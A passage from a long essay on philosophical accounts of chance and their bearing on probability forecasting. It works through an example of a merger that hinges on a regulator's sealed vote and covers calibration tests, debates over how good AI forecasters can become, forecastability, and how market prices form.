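The replies start from sciences that would still rely on probabilities if physics turned out to be deterministic. Loewer's example is an ice cube in warm water. Some of the exact arrangements of molecules that would look like this would develop, under the same laws of motion, into a larger ice cube in warmer water. Physicists explain why nobody sees this happen by showing that such arrangements are extraordinarily improbable. Loewer asks how that probability could explain why the ice melts if it were merely someone's degree of belief, since the ice would melt whatever anyone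 believed.

Loewer's solution uses Lewis's own account of laws, on which the laws of nature are the general truths in the description of the world that best balances simplicity with informativeness. A description may include probabilities if they fit what actually happens. Loewer adds to the deterministic laws of motion a statement that the universe began in a highly ordered state, and a probability distribution over the exact arrangements consistent with that. These additions make the description only slightly less simple and allow it to cover all of thermodynamics. The probabilities do not conflict with the deterministic laws because they apply to how the universe started, not to how one moment leads to the next.

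Glynn makes a similar case for the laws of other sciences. If two pea plants each carry one dominant and one recessive gene for pea shape and for pea colour, Mendel's laws give their offspring a 3/4 chance of round peas and a 1/4 chance of green ones, and so a 3/16 chance of peas that are both. The exact physical state of the plants may already determine the result, in which case the chance according to physics is 0 or 1. Glynn accepts both numbers, holding that an event can have different chances at different levels of description without contradiction, just as it can at different times.

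This gives Glynn an answer to each of Schaffer's three arguments. Mendel's laws are also laws, and they yield chances between 0 and 1. Round green peas are possible given those laws, even if physics rules them out. The complete set of laws is inadmissible relative to the genetic chance, because it contains physical information that bears directly on the outcome. Glynn still thinks that someone who knew every law and the whole history should follow physics and have a credence of 0 or 1.

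Glynn also shows that denying intermediate chances to settled events has an odd consequence. By Mendel's laws, the chance that the offspring does not have round green peas is 0.8125. If physics all but guaranteed round green peas, and only an extremely unlikely quantum event could prevent them, both outcomes would still be physically possible, so Schaffer's argument from possibility would not rule out the 0.8125. If that quantum event were impossible, the argument would require the chance to be 0, even though the genetics would be the same.

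Hoefer's own account makes chances depend on patterns in what actually happens. A chance belongs to a type of set-up, such as a fair toss or a spin of a well-made roulette wheel. A set-up has chances if its results across the world's history are stable and look random, or if a wider pattern covers it. For example, the ball has a 1/43 chance of landing in each slot of a 43-slot roulette wheel, even if nobody has ever built one. Hoefer is less sure about a train due at 09:37. There is a chance that it will be on time if its arrival times scatter around the timetable in the same way for years, but only an overall frequency if it is nearly always late on Fridays and its record drifts from year to year.

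A regulator's secret vote looks more like the unreliable train than the roulette wheel. There may be only a few dozen comparable votes, taken by different officials under different governments, and no law of nature covers them. On Hoefer's account, there may then be no chance of 0.7 that the vote was yes. The forecaster can still have a credence of 0.7, but it has to base that credence on the filings and news stories rather than on a known chance.

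### The coin-tossing machine

The mathematician Persi Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that, as Gallow describes it, controls a toss so finely that a coin placed in it heads up lands heads up. The result hardly seems a matter of chance. Yet a coin tossed by hand could leave the thumb with exactly the same speed and spin, and the obvious difference is that nobody knows in advance how it will land. This is a reason to think that chance in a deterministic world is only a name for ignorance.

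Gallow replies that chance cannot be only a matter of ignorance. A casino could not defend using a loaded die by saying that nobody knew it was loaded. Whether a die is fair depends on how its mass is distributed, and its fairness helps explain how often each face comes up. Gallow wants an account of chance that includes both the ignorance and the physics.

The account builds on mathematics that goes back to Henri Poincaré and others. For example, a roulette wheel might have 36 pockets, alternately black and red, each 10 degrees wide, and a fixed pointer that starts at the edge of a black pocket. If the wheel starts at speed V and friction slows it at a steady rate δ, it turns through V²/(2δ) degrees before it stops. If friction takes 20 degrees per second off its speed every second, the wheel stops on black at a starting speed of 400.25 degrees per second, on red at 400.75 and on black again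 at 401.25. The speeds that lead to black and red alternate in narrow ranges, so almost any smooth spread of credence over the possible speeds gives black a probability of about one half.

"Almost any" leaves out a credence concentrated on the starting speeds that lead to black, which someone with inside information about the spin could reasonably hold. Gallow excludes such cases by using only credences that would be reasonable without any evidence. The chance of black is then the probability that follows from combining a reasonable initial credence about the starting speed with the correct equation for the wheel, which is a fact about the world. Gallow shows that, with some modest assumptions about rationality, chances defined this way obey a version of the Principal Principle.

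These chances are not always unique. Gallow imagines a slot machine run by a program that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long series of results. The owners draw six candidate seeds at random and roll a die to choose one. Exactly one of the six leads to a payout on the 300th pull. An equation that runs from the seed to the payout gives a chance of 1/1000, because about one seed in a thousand wins on that pull. An equation that runs from the die roll to the payout gives 1/6. Someone who knows all this should have a credence of 1/6, since about 1,000 of 6,000 such machines would pay out, rather than about 6. On Gallow's account, 1/1000 is also a genuine chance, but it doesn't reflect the fact that one of the six candidate seeds wins.

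To apply Gallow's method to the merger, we would need an equation relating earlier conditions to the officials' votes, and nobody has one. Even with one, the conditions that lead to yes and no votes might not alternate in thin, even stripes, as those for red and black do on the wheel, and a reasonable initial credence might not be spread smoothly over them. Gallow suggests that in such cases we may only be able to say definitely that the chance lies somewhere in a rather wide interval.

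### Chance relative to an evidence base

If the same payout can have a chance of both 1/6 and 1/1000, "the chance of the payout" is an incomplete description. Handfield and Wilson (2013) build a general theory on this idea in *Chance and Context*. They reject what they call the Chance Exclusion Principle, the assumption that an event has at most one chance at any given time.

Handfield and Wilson trace Lewis's opposition to deterministic chance to the clause about "every detail". The conflict with determinism appears in Lewis's second version of the Principal Principle, not the original. The second version defines the chance at a time as the credence that is reasonable given the complete history of the world up to that time. In a deterministic world, a complete description of the present implies the future, so the credence can only be 0 or 1. Lewis presented the second version as a convenient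 restatement, but Handfield and Wilson argue that it adds a substantial assumption, that admissible history may be as detailed as one likes.

They replace the complete history with a variable G:

P_G(A) = C(A given G)

Here C is again a reasonable initial credence function and P_G(A) is the chance of A relative to G. G consists of an evidence base, which is the body of fact relative to which the chance is defined, and a theory of chance, which links facts of that kind to probabilities. The equation has to hold for every reasonable initial credence function, so P_G exists only if all such functions give the same probabilities conditional on G.

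Different evidence bases give different chances. If the base is the entire history of the world, including the future, every truth has a chance of 1 and every falsehood a chance of 0. Nobody could use that function. If the base is the complete past, the result is Lewis's chance. A much smaller base gives the chances in poker. In a simplified game without betting or folding, the order of the deck fixes the winner before the deal. Broadcasters still show each player's chance of winning, calculated from the visible cards alone.

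The merger has the same structure as the poker hand, with the vote in place of the hidden cards. In this example, the forecaster has read every relevant public document, and the evidence in them supports a probability of 0.7 for a yes vote from any reasonable starting point.

| Evidence base | Chance that the deal closes in time | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.69 | Any careful reader |
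| Public facts and the vote | 0.90 after a yes, 0.20 after a no | Someone who has seen the vote |
| Complete physical state of the world | 0 or 1, if physics is deterministic | Nobody |

All three rows can be true together. An insider who says the chance is 0.9 does not contradict an outsider who says it is 0.69. Handfield and Wilson make the same point with an example in which an honest gambler truly says that his chance of winning is one half, while a cheat at the same table truly says that the honest gambler has no chance.

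### When finer chances take over

The three bases form a series in which each includes everything in the one before. Handfield and Wilson argue that the finer chance, once known, overrides the coarser one. They require chances at different levels to fit together, a condition they call Alignment: if one takes the coarser chance and adds the facts in the finer base, the result must be the finer chance. In the merger, the public-facts chance that the vote was yes and the deal closes is 0.63, and the public-facts chance of a yes vote is 0.7. Dividing gives the public-facts chance of closing given a yes:

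0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9

This equals the chance in the second row, as it should. If the public-facts chance of closing given a yes were 0.8 while the chance relative to the vote was 0.9, an agent who learned of the yes vote and followed both chances would have to be 80% and 90% confident at once. Handfield and Wilson prove that Alignment is necessary and sufficient to rule out this kind of conflict.

Alignment also resolves Schaffer's worry about doomed bets. Someone who follows the public-facts chance updates to 0.9 or 0.2 in the ordinary way after learning the vote. Someone who knew the complete physical state would update to 0 or 1, so they would not pay 60 cents for a contract bound to be worthless.

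Two bases can also overlap without either including the other. Suppose that one insider has seen a yes vote, while another knows only that the main lender has privately decided to pull out. The chance of closing after a withdrawal might be 0.3 if the vote was yes and 0.05 if it was no. If the withdrawal reveals nothing about the vote, the chance relative to public facts and the withdrawal is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225

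The chance relative to a base that contains both facts is 0.3, and it overrides both the first insider's 0.9 and the second insider's 0.225, neither of which overrides the other. Handfield and Wilson's own example involves water levels along the Yarra river and in Melbourne, where the river ends.

### How context picks the base

People rarely say which evidence base they have in mind. Handfield and Wilson propose that the context determines the base, which consists of the facts that could be known by the methods the people in a conversation take for granted. Poker players take the rules of poker for granted, so their evidence base includes the visible cards but not the order of the deck.

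What "could" means depends on context. In an example Handfield and Wilson borrow from Lewis, a man can speak Finnish in the sense that he has the right sort of larynx, but not in the sense that he has learned the language. They also discuss Antony Eagle's principle that something has a chance above zero exactly when it can happen. On this principle, if the meaning of "can" changes with context, so does chance. They hold that everything that counts as chancy on Eagle's principle also does on theirs.

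Handfield and Wilson treat chance as relative to an evidence base, which lets them explain the mistake in a tempting argument against giving the merger a 0.69 chance of closing. The argument is that the chance is 0.9 if the regulator voted yes and 0.2 if it voted no, so it must be one of those two numbers and cannot be 0.69. On their diagnosis, the argument switches evidence bases partway through, because supposing that the vote went a particular way tends to add the vote to the evidence. The conclusion is true relative to that larger base, but it does not count against 0.69 relative to the public facts.

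They add that people who have started to think about the hidden fact find it hard to go back to talking as if it were unavailable. This may be part of why 0.9 seems attractive in the merger example, since the question draws attention to a completed vote.

Their test does not settle every case. A law-abiding reader of public filings could not know the vote, but an investigative reporter with a source inside the regulator perhaps could. Handfield and Wilson can say that the two are speaking in different contexts, but not which context is right for a forecasting question that a stranger posted online.

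Handfield and Wilson also note that the evidence base could be everything a particular agent knows, though they doubt that people ordinarily mean this by "chance". It is still a natural choice for a forecaster. The chance relative to everything the forecaster has seen is the credence that its evidence supports, so two of the three candidate numbers become the same.

### What an outsider should report

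The dispute has little effect on the number a forecaster should give. The table shows what each view implies if the vote was yes but the forecaster cannot see the result.

| View | Chance of closing | What the outsider should report |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, if the future is still open | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 |
| Lewis and Schaffer, if physics is deterministic | 0 or 1 | 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.69 |
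| Hoefer, if regulators' votes follow no stable pattern | Possibly none | 0.69, from the evidence alone |
| Handfield and Wilson, relative to public facts | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The agreement follows from the rules of probability. A forecaster's overall credence in an outcome is the average of its credences in that outcome in each possible case, weighted by the probability of each case. This holds whether it divides the cases by the vote, by the exact state of every molecule or in any other way. A philosopher who believes only in chances of 0 and 1 may accept every calculation in this section under the name "epistemic probability", and Gallow allows that such a disagreement may be only about words.

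The choice of chances still affects how useful the averaging is. If the forecaster divides the possibilities by the vote, it can study the regulator's record and the deal's financing separately and then combine the results. Dividing them by complete physical states does not help, because the forecaster would then need its credence that the chance of closing is 1. That is the same as its credence that the deal will close, which it was trying to find.

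Averaging over chances also gives the wrong answer if the forecaster knows something relevant that those chances leave out. Suppose that announced mergers as a type have an 85% chance of closing on time. A forecaster that knew only that this was an announced merger should report 0.85. Ours has read filings that bear on this deal and on the regulator's likely decision. These filings are inadmissible relative to the 85%, as the witness's report was relative to the coin's 50%, so the forecaster should stay at 0.69. Hoefer similarly concludes, in a medical example, that a woman's chance of breast cancer given her age and whether she has breastfed takes precedence over the chance given her age alone.

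The philosophical differences matter when someone tells a forecaster to "report the chance". If this means the chance given the public facts, the forecaster can follow the instruction. If it means the chance given the vote, the forecaster cannot, because the vote is hidden. Picking the likelier value would mean reporting 0.9, which has a worse expected score than 0.69. If it means the chance given the complete physical state, picking the likelier value leads the forecaster to report 1. Levy's ideal of predicting only the randomness that no further knowledge could remove has this problem in its most extreme form. If physics is deterministic, there is no such randomness, and the ideal forecast for every question is 0 or 1.

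A developer can avoid the ambiguity by specifying in the question which evidence to use. If the question is "Give the probability that the deal closes by 31 December, given the documents you have read", the answer is 0.69 on every view in the table. The wording "given everything published by today" is also clear, but it makes the question harder because the forecaster may have missed something.

The evidence behind a chance matters just as much when the chance comes from someone else. Suppose a trustworthy official who has seen the vote says the chance of closing is now 0.9. The official has not mentioned the result, but only a yes vote would make the chance that high, so the forecaster should raise its own report from 0.69 to 0.9. Lewis notes the same effect in the labyrinth, where if you learn at 11:00 that your chance will have fallen to 26% by 11:30, you can infer that you will have bad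 luck in the first half hour. If an analyst who had read only the same filings as the forecaster gave the 0.9 instead, the forecaster would have a reason to check its own reasoning but would have learned nothing about the vote.

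## How much is hidden fact and how much is still open

The outsider should report 0.69 and expect a Brier score of 0.2139, whatever view of chance it takes. Part of that expected error comes from not knowing the sealed vote and would disappear if the vote leaked. The rest would remain, because it comes from what can still happen after the vote. The size of each part determines how much a better-informed forecaster could gain.

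### Splitting the merger's uncertainty

For a yes-or-no event with probability q, the variance of the outcome is q(1 − q), which is also an honest forecaster's expected Brier score. The law of total variance divides this into two parts. One is the average variance that remains once someone knows a further fact. For the vote this is 0.1110, the insider's expected score. The other is the variance of the probability itself, which is 0.9 after a yes and 0.2 after a no:

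0.7 × (0.9 − 0.69)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.69)² = 0.1029

They add up to 0.2139, so the vote accounts for 48% of the uncertainty.

In Levy's terms, the 0.1029 is epistemic, because more knowledge would remove it, and the 0.1110 is aleatoric. But this division depends on which facts count as knowable. Suppose that, whichever way the vote went, there is a 10% probability that the main lender has already decided in private to pull out. The 0.9 and 0.2 already allow for this, and, as before, a withdrawal would cut them to 0.3 and 0.05. Someone who knew both the vote and the lender's decision would face an average variance of only 0.082.

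| What counts as knowable | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper article on the staff's advice | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| The vote | 0.103 | 0.111 |
| The vote and the lender's decision | 0.132 | 0.082 |
| The complete physical state, if physics is deterministic | 0.214 | 0 |

The outsider reports 0.69 in every row. Anyone who calls the uncertainty about a merger "aleatoric" is making an assumption, usually unstated, about what a forecaster could have found out.

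### One outcome and many possible chances

If the deal closes, the probability that the vote was yes rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. But the closing does not show that 0.9 was the right chance of closing after a yes vote, because 0.8 or 0.95 would fit it about as well. A long record can also fit different sets of chances. If 69 of 100 similar mergers close, each may have had a chance of 0.69. Or 70 may have had a chance of 0.9 and 30 a chance of 0.2, or 69 may have been certain to close and 31 certain to fail.

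*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two possible worlds. In one, rain has a probability of one half every day. In the other, God picked a random set of days before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on all others. No one could tell the two worlds apart from any record of wet and dry days.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) looks for a way round this, first by working from groups to individuals. One can estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year from the death rate among people of his age, sex and habits. But the estimate depends on which characteristics one chooses. This is known as the reference class problem. Adding more characteristics does not solve it, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. A merger forecaster faces the same problem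 in choosing among all announced mergers, those that needed this regulator's approval, and those with similar financing.

Good calibration does not remove the problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) criticises the common inference that a risk score calibrated within a group gives the right probability for each member. People who make this inference assume, without argument, that the group is the relevant one for each person in it.

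Dawid then starts instead with individual forecasts and tests them against outcomes. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, but fails a check of only the odd-numbered days. Dawid's strictest test checks every group of days that one could pick out in advance using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters have the same information and both pass all such checks, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the record grows.

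So a body of information determines the right forecasts, but only in the long run. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the result never determines the probability for a particular merger. No method can guarantee a pass for every possible sequence of weather. Forecasters with more detailed information will also give different probabilities, which average out to the coarser ones, as 0.9 and 0.2 average to 0.69 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Dawid sees nothing to gain from considering the deeper risks if one cannot observe the information behind them. He also rejects judging forecasts as estimates of objective individual risks, partly because "there are no such things!"

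### Testing forecasts without knowing the chances

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask instead whether anyone could catch a forecaster out. An auditor receives case files with outcomes attached. The outcomes are either real or simulated, meaning that a computer has drawn them at random using the forecaster's probabilities. The auditor examines a file and answers 1 or 0. The forecaster passes if, for every auditor in a chosen class,

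|P(answer is 1, real outcomes) − P(answer is 1, simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance.

If a forecaster reports 0.69 for every merger like ours, an auditor who has only the public filings cannot tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with that probability. An auditor who also knew the votes could tell them apart by answering 1 whenever the vote was yes and the deal closed, which happens in 63% of real cases but only 0.7 × 0.69, or 48%, of simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues give the auditor the same description of each case that the forecaster gets, so their test does not penalise a forecaster for facts missing from that description.

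Limited computing power can leave a forecaster uncertain, just as limited evidence can. Dwork and colleagues imagine outcomes that are fixed at 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest, in a pattern that no efficient algorithm can detect. The best feasible forecast is then one half every time, even though every outcome is certain. Similarly, if the regulator posted an encrypted copy of its vote that nobody could decrypt, the best feasible forecast for the merger would still be 0.69.

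In tougher versions of the test, auditors may also see the forecasts, run the forecasting program on new cases, or read its code. Under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty, passing the two toughest versions can require a far more complex forecaster. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors of the risk-assessment tools used in courts query the program itself, not just read its past predictions.

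Two forecasters may both pass every test anyone has run and still disagree. Roth and colleagues show that this disagreement is useful. Suppose model A assigns a probability of 0.69 to each of 1,000 mergers, while model B assigns 0.85 to the 400 cash deals and 0.58 to the other 600.

1. Find a large group on which the models disagree. On the cash deals they differ by 16 points.
2. Compare both with the outcomes. If 82% of the cash deals closed, A is off by 13 points and B by 3.
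3. Correct the worse model. Adding 0.13 to A's forecasts for cash deals lowers its average squared error on them by 0.13², or 0.0169.
4. Repeat. If 60% of the other deals closed, A's forecast for them falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

The models now differ by only 3 points on cash deals and 2 on the rest. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process soon ends. It can end only when the models nearly agree on nearly every case.

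Roth and colleagues guarantee that two models will largely agree, but not that their shared probability will be correct. Two models that haven't seen the votes can both settle on 0.69. They also don't guarantee agreement in every case. They discuss Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree, and suggest referring such people to a panel of experts or giving them the benefit of the doubt. The method also needs large groups of past cases from the same population, which a regulator with a few dozen votes cannot supply.

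Forecasts that nearly agree may still lead to different decisions, as 0.74 and 0.76 do for a contract that costs 75 cents. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models' best actions match too.

Comparing average scores is a simpler use of a long record. The insider's expected lead over the outsider is 0.1029 per merger, and after about 25 mergers that lead would be twice its standard error. The reader of the newspaper article has an expected lead of only 0.0147 and would need about 260 mergers to reach the same point. A record can therefore show that somebody has useful information without showing the chance in any single case.

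### How much better forecasts could get

The same split is behind a dispute over how good AI forecasters can become. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that such forecasting has a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to that limit, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

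Some older evidence supports this. In 2010, Goel, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sport, and 6% smaller for film revenues. For American football, the simple model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record.

Alexander replied in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, that sport is a poor guide because leagues design it to be unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. The markets' gain also looks larger when measured against the right baseline, because it was half as big as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were.

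Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated the point about even matches and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, which made up 37% of their data. The market's error in those games was still only slightly smaller than the simple model's, at 13.0 points against 13.5. Alexander finds this unconvincing because the results on geopolitical questions are so different. The best forecasts in the sports data improved on a constant 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus improve on it by 0.13.

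A constant 50% scores 0.25, so those professionals average about 0.12. That is an upper bound on the irreducible error for those questions, because someone has already achieved it, but the true figure could be lower. Perhaps nearly all of the 0.12 comes from outcomes that are still undecided when people forecast, or perhaps much of it comes from facts that a more diligent reader could infer from public documents. Human scores therefore can't establish the lower bound that Kapoor and Narayanan's claim needs.

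Alexander estimates by analogy how much forecasting can still improve, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfection is 100. The last column below gives the average forecast an AI at the limit would make for an event that will happen, if a market put it at 50%.

| Assumed gain of the best possible AI over the best humans | Score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' gain over simple models in 2010 | 56 | 54% |
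| As large as the gain of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Comparable to the gain of computers over top humans at chess | 85 | 62% |

These figures are rough, as Alexander says, and we can't infer from chess how many hidden facts a forecaster could recover. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans.

In the latest results, AI forecasts about as well as the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) describes a Metaculus tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, though, four of the ten professionals finished above every AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led the AI systems by 20 points. *The AI Forecasting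 Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

Parity between AI and people does not settle the dispute, because an AI that overtakes people must match them first. If AI stays level with people for several years, Kapoor and Narayanan's view will look much stronger. A clear and lasting AI lead would refute their prediction.

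Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes one part of the evidence, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of today's AI systems with the superforecasters of 2024. The two groups answered entirely different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch wants both groups to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same rules and access to information. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone, although trials have shown that teams do better.

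The choice of questions can change a forecaster's average score without any difference in skill. In the merger example, an ideal forecaster would average 0.2139 when the votes are sealed and 0.1110 when they are published. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for such differences becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus tournament avoids the problem by comparing people and AI on the same questions. Hatch responds that Metaculus professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so the company's own teams remain untested against current systems.

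Dominus found that, by 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were shown, after allowing for the number of tests. This could mean that prices are close to the limit, or that many systems stay close to the price they are given.

### Measuring the limit

Two papers by Peter Catt propose measuring how much there is to predict before anyone builds a forecaster. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, defines forecastability as the mutual information between an outcome Y and a declared set of information I:

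forecastability = H(Y) − H(Y given I)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, it equals an honest forecaster's expected loss under the logarithmic score (loss is the score with its sign reversed). Forecastability is therefore the largest improvement in this score anyone can expect from using the information. Catt credits this identity to Timothy DelSole's earlier work on climate prediction.

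For the merger, the outsider's expected loss is 0.619 and the insider's is 0.378. Knowing the vote therefore reduces expected loss by 0.241 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Reading the newspaper article reduces it by only 0.033 nats. A summary of the article could reduce it by at most that much, because processing cannot add information.

Forecastability can also rise and fall with the time horizon. In one example from Catt's *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), a seasonal series with a twelve-step cycle, the latest value provides about 0.14 nats of information about the next step, almost none about the value six steps ahead, and about 0.5 nats about the value twelve steps ahead. Catt suggests measuring this information at each horizon to find where even a perfect method would gain too little to be worth building. Poor forecasts at those horizons reflect a lack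 of information rather than a bad model.

Forecastability always depends on the declared information, so a claim about its limit is precise only if it specifies that information. "Humans are near the limit" could mean the limit for people who read the news, or for people who can also talk to officials. Finding where either limit lies requires estimating mutual information, which takes many comparable cases, and a weather service has these but a forecaster of unusual mergers does not.

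### Two forecasts of 0.69

Suppose the regulator's vote on the merger will leak tomorrow, and a lottery machine will draw one ball on 31 December from 100, of which 69 are red. The right forecast today is 0.69 for both the merger and a red ball. Tomorrow's leak will move the merger forecast to 0.9 or 0.2, but the lottery forecast will stay at 0.69 until the draw.

The forecaster can say how far it expects its forecast to move, but not in which direction. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts is 0.69, and if it were higher, the forecaster should already be reporting the higher number. The expected squared movement tomorrow is 0.1029 for the merger, the same as the hidden part of the variance, and zero for the lottery. By the time both events resolve, the expected total is 0.2139 for each, so about half of the merger's total comes tomorrow.

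The philosopher Brian Skyrms called the stability of a probability its resilience. To measure it, he took a list of facts one might learn, found the largest change any of them would cause in the probability, and subtracted that change from 1. If the list contains only the result of the vote, the largest change is the fall from 0.69 to 0.2, so the merger forecast has a resilience of 0.51. The lottery forecast has a resilience of 1.

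A similar difference arises when forecasters have different amounts of evidence. The forum post *Ranges of Probabilities* compares someone who has seen 6 red and 4 blue balls drawn from an urn with someone who has seen 60 red and 40 blue. Both should put the probability that the next ball is red at roughly 60%. If they began with no idea of the mix, seeing another red ball would raise the first observer's probability from 58% to 62%, but the second's only from 59.8% to 60.2%.

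Records of how forecasts move also give a further test of calibration. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, study how high the forecast for an eventual loser should climb along the way. If it starts at p and each later forecast is the right one for the evidence at that time, the share of losers that ever reach x or more is at most

(p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − x) / x)

If forecasts start at 0.69, up to 25% of the mergers that fail should have stood at 0.9 or higher at some point. In our example, the deals that win approval and then collapse make up 0.07/0.31, or 23%, of failures. One failed deal that once stood at 0.9 therefore doesn't prove the forecast was bad, but a share much larger than 25% would. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner applied this test to the live win probabilities of the sports broadcaster ESPN. In 8,276 basketball games, 6.3% of losing teams had peak win probabilities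 so high that at most 5% of losers should reach them, a small but statistically clear excess. They detected no departure from the expected rate in 1,848 American football games.

Expected movement matters to anyone who can delay a decision. Suppose a supplier can spend $60,000 on equipment that will bring in $100,000 if the merger closes and nothing otherwise. Buying today has an expected profit of $69,000 − $60,000, or $9,000. If the supplier waits for the leak, it can buy only if the vote was yes, when the expected profit is $30,000. A yes vote has probability 0.7, so waiting has an expected profit of $21,000. The supplier should wait unless the delay costs more than $12,000. If the income depended on the lottery draw instead, waiting until tomorrow would gain nothing. Waiting would also gain nothing if the equipment cost $10,000, because the supplier would buy it after either vote.

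### Conditional forecasts and ranges

A forecaster can convey most of this in a slightly longer report: "The probability that the deal closes is 0.69. The probability that the regulator approved it is 0.7. If the regulator approved it, the probability of closing is 0.9, and if not, 0.2." The supplier could use these numbers to work out the value of waiting, and anyone who later learned the vote could update without asking for a new forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that decision makers find the probability of a single outcome hard to use because they also need to know what would make it more or less likely.

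AI systems may be less reliable at conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now preparing a new test. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If the vote was yes, the outcome tests the 0.9 but not the 0.2.

Readers can also mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one. If a lender's withdrawal has nothing to do with the vote, the probability of closing after a withdrawal is 0.225, as before. But suppose the lender hears rumours about the vote, and would withdraw with probability 0.2 after a no and 0.05 after a yes. A withdrawal then suggests that the vote was no, and the probability of closing falls to 0.14. Part of that fall comes from the evidence about the vote rather than from losing the money. Researchers at the institute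 are studying the distinction with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the effect.

Some forecasters give a range instead of a single probability. In *Ranges of Probabilities*, Alice says that a candidate has a 36.5% chance of winning, and Bob says 30% to 43%. Alice objects that Bob would have to bet at the midpoint anyway, and that there is no "true probability" for him to be unsure about. According to the post, Bob's range describes where his forecast may move as he gets more evidence, which Alice's number leaves out.

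A range can still mislead readers who don't know what it means. "20% to 90%" for the merger sounds as if the forecaster knows almost nothing. Its midpoint is 55%, although the forecaster's credence is 69%, and it doesn't show what news would change the forecast. The conditional report avoids these problems because it gives the overall probability first and ties each of the other numbers to a named event.

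A forecaster cannot cover every hidden fact, since ten yes-or-no facts would produce 1,024 combinations, but it can pick the one that would move its reported probability most. The expected squared movement is 0.0147 for the newspaper article, 0.0240 for the lender's private decision and 0.1029 for the vote, so the vote is the fact to mention.

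## The market price as a target

The merger forecaster cannot see the vote, but it may be able to see the contract's market price. That price is 83 cents, which is 14 cents more than the forecaster's own evidence suggests the contract is worth. The traders may have better evidence, or something unrelated to evidence may have pushed the price up. Anyone who treats the price as the right answer needs to know which of these explains the gap.

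### Where the 0.83 comes from

Suppose the traders have read everything the forecaster has read and have also heard a tip about the vote. Whichever way the vote went, the tip is right 80% of the time. A favourable tip then has a probability of 0.62: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for a correct tip after a yes vote, plus 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for a wrong tip after a no vote. Given a favourable tip, the probability of a yes vote is 0.56/0.62, or 0.903, and the probability that the deal closes is

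0.903 × 0.9 + 0.097 × 0.2 = 0.83

After an unfavourable tip, the probability of a yes vote is 0.14/0.38, or 0.368, and the same calculation gives a price of 0.46. The average of the two prices, weighted by the tips' probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, is 0.69, which is the outsider's number.

| Who reports | Evidence | Report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public documents | 0.69 | 0.2139 |
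| Market | Public documents and the tip | 0.83 or 0.46 | 0.1809 |
| Insider | Public documents and the vote | 0.90 or 0.20 | 0.1110 |

The tip improves the expected score by 0.0330, about a third of the improvement from seeing the vote. In this example the price is a credence based on richer evidence than the forecaster has, but it is still not the full-state chance. About one favourable tip in ten is wrong, and in those cases the price is 0.83 while the chance of closing, given the vote, is 0.2.

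A forecaster that sees the 83-cent price and knows how the traders arrived at it can infer that the tip was favourable, and should also move its probability to 0.83. This assumes that the price equals the traders' credence, which is true only under certain conditions.

### From traders' beliefs to a price

Fan, Sun and Zhao explain in *Whether Is Not When* (2026) that anyone on Polymarket can exchange one digital dollar for a pair of shares, one that pays out on Yes and one that pays out on No. The two prices should therefore add up to a dollar. If Yes costs 83 cents, a trader who gives the merger a probability of 0.9 wants to buy Yes, and a trader who gives it 0.7 wants to buy No for 17 cents. The price settles where the two sides balance, which depends on how much each trader stakes.

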